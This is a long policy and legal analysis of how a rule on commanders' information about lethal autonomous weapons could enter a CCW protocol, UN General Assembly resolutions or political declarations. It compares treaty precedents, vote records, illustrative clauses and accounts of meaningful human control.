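Parliamentary researchers in Germany finished a paper on human control ten days before the conference opened. Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) puts "information and understanding of the system" first among its criteria for effective human control, ahead of predictability, monitoring, the ability to intervene and the attribution of responsibility. The paper treats information as a separate criterion, which the Geneva drafts never did, but it does not represent the view of the parliament or the government.

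Peru's ambassador chaired the committee responsible for autonomous weapons at the conference, and promised to work impartially. In the GGE, Peru's delegation had wanted the final report to keep the review of modified weapons and the requirements of predictability and reliability, and to mention traceability and explainability.

States were scheduled to deliberate from 16 to 20 November (Travers, 2026, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*) but finished on Saturday the 21st. According to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules within a short time, and the opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the convention's members.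 The two counts may measure slightly different things, but both show that the opponents were in the minority.

Because the talks required consensus, a minority of states could weaken the outcome. Reuters attributes the weakened outcome to Russia's opposition, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to both Russia and the United States. The parties gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, with meetings in 2027, and left open whether it will be legally binding. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presents the decision as the start of a path towards an international agreement.

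Negotiators can reintroduce the deleted clauses during those two years. When the Chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer, he acknowledged that it might become part of future negotiations. Supporters of the prohibition on effects that cannot be anticipated could also propose it again, but they would need the agreement of Israel, which opposed it in September.

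## How the duty could be written into a CCW instrument

Any delegation that wants an information standard will have to propose a text when CCW states resume work in 2027. The convention's protocols are obvious models. The GGE on LAWS *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records a mandate to consider "the example of existing protocols within the Convention" and lists a draft Protocol VI from eleven states, most of them Latin American. Under the *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it.

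### The drafter's choices

| Question | Options | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have the information? | The commander who authorises the attack, the operator who activates the weapon, or both | Whether anyone has to notice a change between the order and the launch |
| About what? | The weapon alone, or also the area, the targets and the military advantage | Whether anyone has to combine error rates with local traffic |
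| When? | At authorisation, at activation, or again at intervals | How old the information may be when the weapon strikes |
| To what threshold? | "Sufficient", "reasonably available" or "all feasible" | Whether very little information can be enough |
| What if some is missing? | No attack, narrower limits, a worst-case assumption, or only a duty to try | Whether the rule can ever stop an attack |

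Article 57 of Additional Protocol I addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which can mean several people, so an information standard should probably set a separate duty for each of them. The commander needs to know the purpose of the attack, the expected civilian harm and the weapon's limits. The operator who activates the munition an hour later needs to know which software it is running and whether anything in the area has changed. Nobody would have to check for such changes if the rule covered only the commander. Covering only the operator would make a junior soldier answer for intelligence that he has no power to order. Neither the commander nor the operator can commission tests, so the state needs its own duty to supply the results.

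Under the ICRC's position paper, users activating a weapon would have to take account of all reasonably foreseeable changes before it strikes. A commander who launches at two o'clock would then need to know that the local school closes at three.

The threshold words impose different requirements. "All feasible" sets how much effort the commander must make, and "reasonably available" sets which information she must use, however little there is. Only "sufficient" requires a level of knowledge, and it means little unless the text says what the information must be sufficient for, such as estimating how many civilian vehicles the munition will flag.

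### What earlier treaties suggest

CCW Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances. Amended Protocol II, the 1996 text on mines, repeats this definition and adds a list of relevant circumstances, including the mines' short- and long-term effects on civilians, possible protective measures such as fences and monitoring, the available alternatives, and military requirements. An instrument on autonomous weapons could include a similar list, with items such as whether staff could make a new traffic count before the attack has to begin. The list would help a commander decide what to consider, but it would not ensure that she had much information when she decided.

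Amended Protocol II also contains a much stricter rule. Article 6(1) prohibits using remotely delivered mines, which aircraft or artillery scatter over an area, unless the user records them. The record must give the estimated location and area, the number and types of mines, the date and time of laying, and how long the mines take to destroy themselves. The user must always record the mines, but has to mark the ground only "when feasible". The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan have accepted this protocol. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, so these governments have already made it unlawful to use one kind of autonomous weapon without recording certain facts.

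The precedent is limited because a minefield record mainly helps people find the mines later, and an officer can complete it without knowing who lives nearby.

Article 3(8) of the same protocol repeats the presumption in Additional Protocol I that, in case of doubt, the enemy is not using a house or school for military action. Existing law has no similar rule for the number of civilians present, but a drafter could add one by requiring a commander without a current count to assume the highest number she can't reasonably rule out.

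Protocol V, which deals with unexploded and abandoned munitions, shows how weak a duty about information can be. According to the UK government's *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* (2023), Article 4 requires parties to record and retain information on the munitions they use or abandon "to the maximum extent possible and as far as practicable". After active hostilities end, they must share it with whoever controls the area, again as far as practicable and subject to their "legitimate security interests". A technical annex explains what to record, including the areas targeted and the approximate number and type of munitions, but applying it is voluntary. These qualifiers made sense for a rule covering most explosive munitions in a war, but they make a breach hard to prove, because an army can nearly always argue that better records were impracticable.

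The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW, relies on fixed rules. Under Article 2(2)(c), printed in the UK government's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010), a munition escapes the ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
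- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each also has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell passes because it releases two heavy submunitions that search for armoured vehicles with their own sensors. The ICRC counts such sensor-fused munitions as autonomous weapons. An inspector can check the five conditions in a factory, and a general can't argue that the limit on submunitions depends on the circumstances. But the conditions cover the weapon's design, not its results. A shell with ten submunitions fails where one with nine would pass, although the tenth adds little danger. The article also doesn't set how often the self-destruction mechanism must work.

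Amended Protocol II sets performance figures for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines. The self-destruction mechanism and a backup must together leave no more than one mine in a thousand working after 120 days. A developer could meet this with a mechanism that fails 10% of the time and a backup that fails 1% of the time, if the failures are independent. Showing this takes about 330 trials without a failure if the two are tested separately, and about 3,000 if they are tested in combination. An information standard could similarly let a state meet a low limit on strikes against hospitals by combining a classifier with programmed no-strike coordinates, and give the commander the test results for both.

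Fixed rules seem to work best for facts that an armed force controls and that stay the same wherever it sends the weapon, such as the software version or the number of trials. They work less well for civilian traffic, because a count that stays accurate for half an hour in the desert may stay accurate for only a minute or two near a village. For such facts, a treaty could require each state to set in advance its own limits on how old the information can be in different kinds of area.

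### Three illustrative clauses

The following clauses are illustrations, and no state has proposed them in these words.

Illustrative clause 1 sets a strict minimum: "No one shall authorise or activate an attack with an autonomous weapon system without current information on (a) what the system will engage and the errors it is known to make; (b) the conditions in which testers have approved it; (c) the civilians and military objectives in the whole area of operation; and (d) the expected military advantage. Each State shall set in advance how old information under (c) may be. Anyone who lacks this information shall cancel the attack, or reduce its area, duration or targets until the information covers the attack."

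> **Illustrative clause 2 (duty of feasible effort).** Those who authorise or activate an attack with an autonomous weapon system shall do everything feasible to obtain the information they need to assess its expected effects. They shall decide in good faith on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

> Illustrative clause 3 (political commitment): States should, as appropriate, provide commanders and operators with adequate information on the capabilities, limitations and expected effects of autonomous weapon systems before they use them.

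Suppose an enemy column will reach the commander's troops in thirty minutes. She wants to send a loitering munition with one warhead to search the district for it. Testers have approved the software for today's conditions, in which it has the same 95% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate as before. The last traffic count found ten military vehicles and 190 civilian ones, but it is six hours old. The enemy has since shelled a neighbouring town, and families may be fleeing through the district. A flagged vehicle has a 71% chance of being military if the old count is still right, but a 19% chance if there are now 1,990 civilian vehicles. A drone could make a new count, but that would take 45 minutes. One of her patrols can watch a single stretch of road, where it sees five military vehicles and four civilian ones.

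Under the first clause, she may not search the whole district, assuming her state treats a six-hour-old count as out of date for inhabited areas. She may send the munition to the stretch of road the patrol is watching if the patrol's count stays current until the strike. There, a flagged vehicle has about a 98% chance of being military. She gives up the chance to hit the rest of the column, and without the patrol she would have to use another weapon or let the column come closer. Her own soldiers might be harmed as a result.

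Under the second clause she has to question the patrol and any neighbouring units, and look for recent pictures. She does not have to wait for the drone, because the column would arrive first. Once she has done this, the clause does not stop her from searching the whole district. Existing law still requires a reasonable belief that the target is military, but it is hard to say whether she has one when the chance could be anywhere between 19% and 71%.

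The third clause would hardly affect her decision. Her state could cite a manual and a training course from two years earlier. She would not breach the clause by launching without calling the patrol, because it only makes a recommendation to states.

The strict clause has weaknesses too. A state could set its limit at twelve hours, which would keep the old count current, unless the protocol also set a maximum or required states to justify their limits to one another. A commander with a fresh count of 1,990 civilian vehicles would also satisfy the clause, and only the rules on distinction and proportionality could prohibit her from launching.

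Negotiators could combine the first two clauses. The duty could be absolute for facts within the armed force's control, namely the software version, the target profile, the tested conditions and a current no-strike list. For facts that depend on the enemy and on civilians, she would have to make every feasible effort to obtain them. If that failed, she would have to narrow the attack or assume the worst plausible number. In this example that number is 1,990 civilian vehicles, and assuming it would almost certainly rule out a search of the whole district.

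The softer advice could go in a voluntary annex, as in Protocol V. This might suit governments that dislike new obligations. According to Løvold, delegates considered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" on the last night of November's Review Conference before settling for a vaguer phrase.

### The ICRC's proposals

The ICRC's main proposal on unpredictable autonomous weapons, set out in its position paper, is a treaty ban on those whose design means that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The reasoning is that a user of such a weapon is in effect attacking without knowing what it will do.

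This would keep the worst weapons away from commanders, but it would not ensure that commanders know anything about the weapons that remain. The recommended wording does not specify who must be able to understand the effects. The paper's explanation mentions both the time of the legal review and the time of use, and the clause would be better if it included both.

The choice between "and" and "or" also matters. The recommendation has "predicted and explained", but the paper's summary has "understood, predicted or explained". Suppose testers have measured a classifier's errors thoroughly, but nobody can explain why it makes them. Under the recommendation's wording, the ban would seem to cover a weapon that uses the classifier, because one of the three conditions is missing. Under the summary's wording, a state could argue that the ban applies only when all three are impossible. This could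 be true of many neural networks, so negotiators would have to decide whether good predictions can make up for poor explanations, as they often can for the decision to attack.

The ICRC also doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm, because people could predict its behaviour only as probabilities. But commanders already rely on probabilities when they fire artillery, and the 71% figure above is also a probability. The objection is stronger where nobody has measured the probabilities in similar conditions, or where the swarm can behave in ways that never appeared in testing.

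In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC tied the prohibition on effects that users cannot anticipate to the requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and argued that together they put the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. It also wanted testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". It proposed two additions, a ban on weapons triggered by people and a restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. With these, commanders would not need to know some things that they usually cannot find out. A drafter who adopted them could write a shorter information clause, but the instrument would also forbid some attacks that would have been lawful.

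### The 2023 draft articles

The most useful list of facts comes from governments that were more cautious about new law. In the *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States named six kinds of information that may help a commander to judge proportionality:

- the presence of civilians or civilian objects in the area during the time of operation
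- how many military targets the weapon might find there
- how well it identifies, selects and engages such targets
- the danger to civilians when it does
- how effective any precautions are
- how its use is expected to protect friendly forces or civilians, or to weaken or divert the enemy

A commander needs the first three for the traffic calculation. The last covers military advantage, which the lists by Moyes, Boulanin and colleagues, and Amoroso and Tamburrini leave out.

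But the six governments wrote only that commanders "should consider all information that is relevant and available", which "may include" the items on the list. The draft articles set out no consequence if an item is unavailable. The preceding sentence, which is binding, forbids a commander to authorise an attack when she "has assessed" that the civilian harm will be excessive. On a literal reading, a commander who has made no assessment does not breach it. She might still breach the ordinary proportionality rule, which the draft articles leave unchanged.

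Article 2 of the draft articles is somewhat stronger. It requires a combatant who relies on a weapon's autonomous functions to do so in good faith, in light of the information available, and with due diligence. Whether the reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what alternatives exist and how urgent the situation is. In the scenario, an investigator could ask the commander why she searched the whole district when the patrol offered a safer alternative, and she could answer that the column was thirty minutes away.

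The draft articles expressly create no new legal obligations. The United States has said that states should spell out how IHL applies to these weapons and how to implement its requirements effectively. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, reported that Austria, the State of Palestine and Pakistan proposed new legal rules instead at the session where the six governments presented their text. The GGE eventually agreed on a non-binding structure. The *Statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2023) responded that more specific and practical regulation would be needed.

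An information standard could supply some of that detail by making the six items a mandatory checklist. The governments that wrote the list would struggle to argue that it is irrelevant or unworkable, but they would probably resist being required to use it.

### Showing that a state has complied

If a rule makes information a condition of attack, someone must be able to establish later what the decision-maker had been told. The minefield record is a good model. For the munition, staff could record the software version, target profile, search area and time limit, the latest traffic count and its time, any missing facts, and the commander's own estimate of the harm. A computer should timestamp the record before launch to prevent anyone from fabricating a convincing one after a disaster. Amended Protocol II requires parties to keep copies of minefield records at a level of command high enough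 to keep them safe. Parties should likewise keep copies of the briefing record outside the unit that carried out the attack.

A weapon's log can show which image made the munition dive and other details that the briefing record cannot. But a loitering munition normally destroys its memory on impact, so the armed force can keep the log only if the munition transmits it first, and jamming may prevent this. The launcher can at least store the settings the crew loaded. Under heavy jamming, investigators may have to rely on those settings, the briefing record and whatever they find at the site.

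Records become more valuable when someone compares many of them with the results. Suppose that in each of 20 attacks, staff told the commander that the first vehicle the munition flagged had a 71% chance of being military. About 14 of the 20 munitions should then have hit military vehicles. If the forecasts were right and the attacks independent, the chance of eight or fewer doing so would be about 0.4%. If that happened, the error rates or the traffic counts were probably wrong, even if every form was complete.

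The draft articles call for internal mechanisms to report incidents that may involve violations, investigations or other reviews, and appropriate action afterwards, including holding personnel accountable. But if a commander launches without any information and happens to hit a tank, there may be no incident to report. A protocol could require a review whenever the record is missing or incomplete, regardless of what the weapon hit.

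These investigations would be internal, and other governments would see little of them. No CCW protocol provides for inspectors. Parties to Amended Protocol II meet every year and report on matters such as legislation, training and steps taken to meet technical requirements. Under an information standard, they could also report how many attacks they had reviewed for missing information, without identifying the attacks.

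Prosecuting an individual should require more than a missing form. Amended Protocol II requires states to take measures to ensure penal sanctions against people who, in breach of the protocol, wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians. An information protocol could follow this model, leaving most incomplete records to military discipline and reserving prosecution for people who knowingly ignored a serious risk. The record could be evidence of that knowledge, for instance if it included a warning that the traffic count was useless and the commander signed it and launched anyway.

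A superior could also be liable under Article 86(2) of Additional Protocol I if he had information that should have alerted him to a subordinate's breach and did not take all feasible steps to prevent or punish it. A general whose monthly summary showed that a third of launches had no current count could not easily claim ignorance. The state remains responsible for its own unlawful acts whether or not a court convicts anyone, as the GGE on LAWS reaffirmed in 2022.

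### Secrecy, burden and paper compliance

Governments will object that an enemy could exploit these records. A list of untested conditions shows when a munition is likely to fail, and a traffic count may reveal where a drone or an informant was. The existing protocols partly address this concern. Under Article 9 of Amended Protocol II, parties keep their minefield records during the fighting and, subject to reciprocity, may withhold them from the other side while either has forces in the other's territory. An information standard needs even less disclosure, because its main purpose is to inform the state's own commander. States could therefore be required to keep the records without publishing them.

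Secrecy remains a serious obstacle to outside scrutiny. If a strike kills civilians, the attacking state can cite its security interests and release nothing. A protocol could require it to release a summary of the investigation after a fixed period, though the states that use these weapons most would probably oppose this.

The burden depends on how the rule treats large numbers of attacks. If a force launches 300 munitions a day and each needs a fifteen-minute briefing, the briefings take 75 hours of staff time a day. If the munitions search in groups of ten, with each group covering the same area under the same conditions, one briefing per group reduces this to seven and a half hours. The mine rules contain a similar concession. A record must show the exact position of every mine whenever feasible, but for mines laid in rows, the position of the row is enough. Software can fill in the version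 number and tested conditions. A defensive gun such as C-RAM could have one briefing for each period of operation, and its crew would update the briefing when something changed.

States with small armed forces might still struggle to test weapons or train staff. Amended Protocol II allowed states to defer some technical requirements for up to nine years for mines they already had, and provided for technological help in the meantime. An information protocol could offer something similar for old equipment, but nine years would be far too long for software that changes every few months. A state that can't find out how a weapon behaves also has good reason not to use it near civilians.

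Staff could complete every record without checking the facts, for example by copying yesterday's traffic count or writing "low risk" in every box. The tests behind the records may also be weak. Stop Killer Robots warned in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE, that realistic simulations could indicate behaviour only for simpler, deterministic autonomous weapons. A certificate based on simulations of a complex weapon might therefore give the commander very little useful information. In its statement on accountability, Stop Killer Robots (2026) called users' "functional understanding" a key component of meaningful human control, but a signature is poor evidence that a user has this understanding.

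Auditors are more likely to catch records written only for show if they check a random sample, including records of attacks that went well, against the original drone pictures and test reports. Comparing forecasts with results would expose staff who always wrote "low risk", at least where someone could establish what the weapons hit.

A commander might also argue that she was not at fault because she had followed the procedure and completed the record. The protocol could rule out this argument by providing that a complete record does not make an attack lawful, and that the commander must stop the attack if she has reason to think the record is wrong.

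## General Assembly resolutions and other political commitments

A CCW protocol needs the consent of every participating party, but the UN General Assembly decides by vote. Neither the United States nor Russia could therefore stop it from recommending a standard for what a person must know before deciding to attack, or from convening a conference to negotiate a treaty containing one. Either country could still ignore the recommendation and decline to join the treaty.

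### What the Assembly can do

The UN Charter lets the General Assembly discuss the regulation of armaments and make recommendations to states. The Assembly has four main options for an information standard.

- It could state the standard in a resolution, for example that a commander should have a current estimate of the civilians in the search area. Calling the text a declaration would make it more solemn but no more binding.
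- It could ask the Secretary-General for a report on how armed forces brief their commanders. The UN's staff would have to write the report, but states could decline to contribute.
- It could hold consultations, which would bring in the more than sixty UN members outside the CCW.
- It could convene a conference to negotiate a treaty.

An Assembly recommendation can affect the law indirectly, by showing that states believe a rule already binds them. In 1961 the Assembly declared that using nuclear weapons was contrary to international law, by 55 votes to 20 with 26 abstentions. The International Court of Justice considered this and later resolutions in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It accepted that resolutions "may sometimes have normative value", but found that these did not prove that states believed they were bound, noting how many had voted against them or abstained. Under the same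 test, a resolution on the information commanders need before attacking with autonomous weapons would be weak evidence of customary law if the states that make and use the weapons voted against it.

The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority of members present and voting for important questions, including recommendations on peace and security, and a simple majority for other questions. Abstentions don't count as votes. According to a Stop Killer Robots count cited by Jurist, 98 states support or are open to negotiating a binding instrument. If 98 members voted for a treaty conference, 50 would have to vote against it to block it, even under the two-thirds rule.

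Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports criticism that the CCW's consensus rule gives each state a de facto veto, and notes that the convention's parties adopted their most recent protocol in 2003. But a state that wants a treaty may still prefer to negotiate it within the CCW. India voted for the Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, yet its delegation called the CCW the appropriate forum (Government of India, *India's Explanation of Vote*, 2025).

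### The Arms Trade Treaty and the nuclear ban

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates international transfers of conventional weapons, began with a 2006 resolution asking the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The United States cast the only vote against the resolution. In 2009 it agreed to support negotiations on condition that the conference work by consensus, and the Assembly accepted that condition. The first conference ended without agreement in July 2012, when the United States, Russia and others asked for more time. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a second conference in March 2013.

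Supporters then took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The conference's rules had therefore mattered more than its location. If the Assembly convened a conference on autonomous weapons that also worked by consensus, opponents could block a text in New York just as they can in Geneva. But if only a few states rejected the text, the Assembly could still adopt it by vote.

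The Arms Trade Treaty also contains a useful precedent on information. Article 6(3) forbids a state to authorise a transfer if it "has knowledge at the time of authorization" that the arms would be used for genocide or certain war crimes. Alone, this rule might give a government a reason not to investigate. Article 7 reduces the problem by requiring exporters to assess the risk of serious violations beforehand, considering relevant factors such as information from the importing state. An information standard could likewise combine a ban on some attacks with a duty to find out whether the ban applies. But the treaty does not specify how much an exporter must know, so the drafters of an information standard would have to add that requirement themselves.

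The General Assembly chose to have the nuclear ban negotiated at a conference that could decide by vote. It approved the mandate in December 2016 by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. Negotiators adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. They worked quickly partly because no nuclear-armed state took part. None has joined since, so the treaty binds no state that has nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of its adoption that they did not intend ever to join.

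Major powers have also stayed out of the Arms Trade Treaty. Russia and India have not joined. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it but never ratified it, and announced in 2019 that it did not intend to. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, so a state's position can change after its first vote.

An information standard without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out many of the commanders who most need it. American crews could use the Phalanx, and Israeli crews the Harpy, without meeting it. Civilians under attack by those forces would gain little from a strict rule that 98 other states had accepted. Their absence would probably still matter less than it does for the nuclear ban, because many more states can buy a loitering munition than can build a nuclear weapon. If treaty states could not lawfully launch a munition without test results, manufacturers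 in other states would have to supply those results to sell to them. Officers from treaty states would also have reason to ask for test results before joining an allied attack.

### Four years of votes

The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each resolution in the autumn, and the full Assembly normally votes on it in December. The committee results for the first three years below come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Løvold reported the 2026 vote. The plenary results come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and the corresponding records for 2024 and 2025. Each result gives votes for, votes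 against and abstentions.

| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | States' views and a report from the Secretary-General |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Informal consultations in 2025 |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | CCW parties to work towards completing the elements |
| Draft L.37 (2026) | 163–5–9 | No vote known by 5 December | CCW to begin negotiations on an instrument |

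The committee voted on the 2026 draft on 29 October. The full Assembly does not appear to have voted on it by 5 December, though it had adopted the previous two resolutions by 2 December of their respective years.

In the first resolution, the General Assembly asked for views on several subjects, including "the role of humans in the use of force", but not on what those humans should know, according to the text published by the United Nations. The Secretary-General's report drew on submissions from 73 states and 33 civil society organisations (Klare and Liang, 2024, *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*). *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2024) describes the report as a summary of these submissions, "without prejudice to their individual positions". A state could therefore propose an information requirement without committing any other state to it.

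The UN General Assembly repeated the phrase about the role of humans in a 2024 resolution. According to UNODA, the resolution also set up consultations on the report, including proposals that the Geneva group might not have examined in detail. A standard for the information humans need when deciding to attack would have fitted this description well. Stop Killer Robots counted 96 states at the meeting in May 2025, and afterwards urged the Assembly to set the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026.

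In its 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly stressed the role of humans in ensuring "responsibility and accountability" and compliance with international law. It called on CCW parties to work towards completing the Geneva elements "with a view to future negotiations". The resolution gives a reason for keeping people involved, but it does not specify whether a commander needs information such as a traffic count.

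In 2026 the First Committee went further with a resolution, quoted by Løvold, that urged the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" covering these weapons. An "instrument" can be non-binding, so some of the 163 states that voted for the resolution may not want a treaty. If the count of 98 states open to binding rules is right, at least 65 of the 163 were not among them. Three weeks later, the CCW's Review Conference also left the legal form undecided.

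The states opposing the resolutions have changed over time. India voted against the first resolution, and the United States voted for the first two. According to the United Nations, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the second in the full Assembly. In October 2026 the United States and Israel also voted no, along with those three. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) records that Russia also voted separately against several paragraphs, including those that set up the New York consultations.

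The Assembly has addressed human control more directly in the case of nuclear weapons. On 1 December 2025 it adopted a resolution on AI in the systems that command them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution asks nuclear-armed states to keep human control over those systems. The First Committee had approved it by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, compared with 166 to 5 with five abstentions for a broader resolution on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Nuclear politics probably explains much of the difference, but a resolution that sets a specific duty would probably still lose the votes of some states that support general statements of concern.

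### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Other political texts contain more about what commanders should know. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Under the declaration, endorsing states should train people who use military AI or approve its use so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The training should enable "appropriate context-informed judgments" and reduce the risk of automation bias.

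This provision covers the commander as well as the operator, and connects knowledge of the weapon to a judgement about the circumstances. Another provision would have states make the methods, data sources and documentation behind military AI transparent to their own defence personnel. Legal reviewers could use it to ask what the testers left out.

Training ends long before an attack, and the declaration does not require current information about the place to be attacked. A commander could have passed an excellent course on the munition's classifier and still have only a six-hour-old traffic count. She might know from her training that the count is too old, but the declaration would not stop her from launching. The declaration also doesn't define "sufficiently" or provide for anyone to check whether states have done what they endorsed.

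The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, have produced three further texts. About sixty states, including the United States and China, endorsed a Call to Action in The Hague in February 2023. They called for military personnel to understand the characteristics and limitations of the AI they use. A similar number of states endorsed a Blueprint for Action in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not.

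Under the Blueprint, relevant personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs" of military AI. The first three verbs resemble the properties that the GGE later removed from its text. It is strange to ask operators to be able to trust outputs, because an operator with good reason to doubt an output needs permission to reject it. Such a rule could also add to the automation bias that the Political Declaration is meant to reduce. The sentence makes more sense as a duty on developers to build trustworthy systems.

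The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, had the least support. Only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed its text, Pathways to Action, which affirms human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and supports testing, risk assessment and operator training. The United States and China did not endorse it, although the United States had endorsed two earlier REAIM texts and written its own declaration.

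### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense has a more detailed standard in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department first issued it in November 2012, before the CCW began its talks, and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

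The directive also requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators" so that they can make "informed and appropriate decisions in engaging targets". The interface must give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Such a display could have helped the officer whose Patriot fired at a missile that didn't exist. The directive also provides for training and doctrine that help commanders and operators understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of the system's autonomy" in realistic conditions.

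The directive also addresses the age of the information by requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A loitering munition that reached the edge of the district could not continue into the next town without that input. But the directive does not set the size of the district or require a new traffic count if the munition stays inside the district for three hours.

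Senior officials must check some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding to confirm that the design and testing meet the directive's requirements. Exempt weapons include those that defend a base or vehicle under an operator's supervision, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. An operator may therefore receive a weapon that these officials have not examined, although the rules on interfaces and training still apply.

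The directive is an order within the department, though not a treaty. A programme manager who ignores it can lose approval for a weapon, whereas a government that ignores the Political Declaration risks only criticism. But the department can rewrite or cancel the directive without anyone else's approval, although Congress requires it to report changes within 30 days. In February 2026, OpenAI published language from its contract with the department that cited the 2023 version, which is the latest clear evidence that this version remained in force.

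### Whether political commitments help or delay a treaty

Supporters of political commitments can argue that they are faster to agree than treaties. The United States published the Political Declaration and revised it with other governments within nine months, while the CCW's parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 without agreeing on a binding rule. Governments that would never accept a treaty can also join a political commitment, and armed forces can adopt its wording without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. Clear instructions in a manual issued next month help a commander more than a strict treaty that her country may join in ten years.

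The nuclear ban treaty weakens the argument that political commitments are faster to negotiate than treaties, since states negotiated it faster than the Political Declaration. Treaties are slow mostly when the states they would restrain have to agree to them. In the political texts, states avoided some of that delay by using words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently", which each government can interpret for itself. None of the political texts discussed above requires a commander to call off an attack if she lacks information.

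Political commitments are also easy to abandon. The United States helped write or endorsed most of them, then declined the A Coruña text and voted against the Assembly's 2026 resolution. The Pentagon had also scrapped the armed forces' practices for reducing civilian harm before the strike on the school in Minab. A government can also withdraw from a treaty, but it usually has to give notice and explain its decision to the other parties.

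Opponents of a treaty may also offer a political text in its place. Løvold reports that the United States and Russia prefer voluntary guidelines to a protocol. If the new CCW talks end with guidelines that commanders should receive "adequate information", governments could claim to have solved the problem and resist further negotiations. Political texts have sometimes led to treaties, though. The Assembly adopted a declaration of principles on outer space in 1963, and states wrote most of them into the Outer Space Treaty four years later. But the United States and the Soviet Union both supported those principles, whereas the United States and Russia now oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons.

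The wording would affect which of these happens. A declaration that only advised states to inform commanders "as appropriate", like the third illustrative clause, would give negotiators almost nothing to turn into law. The Assembly could instead recommend that states keep a dated record of the briefing for every attack, and ask the Secretary-General to collect their experience of doing so. A few armed forces could try this in exercises during 2027 and publish how long the briefings took and how often a missing fact led a commander to narrow or cancel an attack. Negotiators in Geneva could then weigh this evidence when governments argued that such a duty was unworkable.

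## Whether adequate information preserves meaningful human control

A commander could receive every fact that a strict information standard requires and still be unable to stop a munition she has launched. Whether she controls the weapon depends on what counts as control, and proposed definitions differ widely on the role of information.

### Five accounts of control

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, began with a case that almost everyone rejects. A person who presses a fire button whenever a computer tells her to, without understanding the situation, does not have control "in a substantive sense". Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* proposes four conditions that would rule this out:

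- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the intended result, the weapon and the setting
- timely human judgement and action, with a chance to intervene
- accountability to a certain standard

The first condition makes the second possible, because nobody can give a user accurate information about a weapon that behaves unpredictably. The third condition is separate, because a commander may know everything about an attack and still have no chance to intervene in it.

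Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, based a more general theory on "guidance control", an idea from the philosophy of free will. They set two conditions, tracking and tracing. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, a study of physicians' attitudes to decision-support software, quotes both. Tracking requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Tracing requires its actions to be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" in at least one person who designs or interacts with it.

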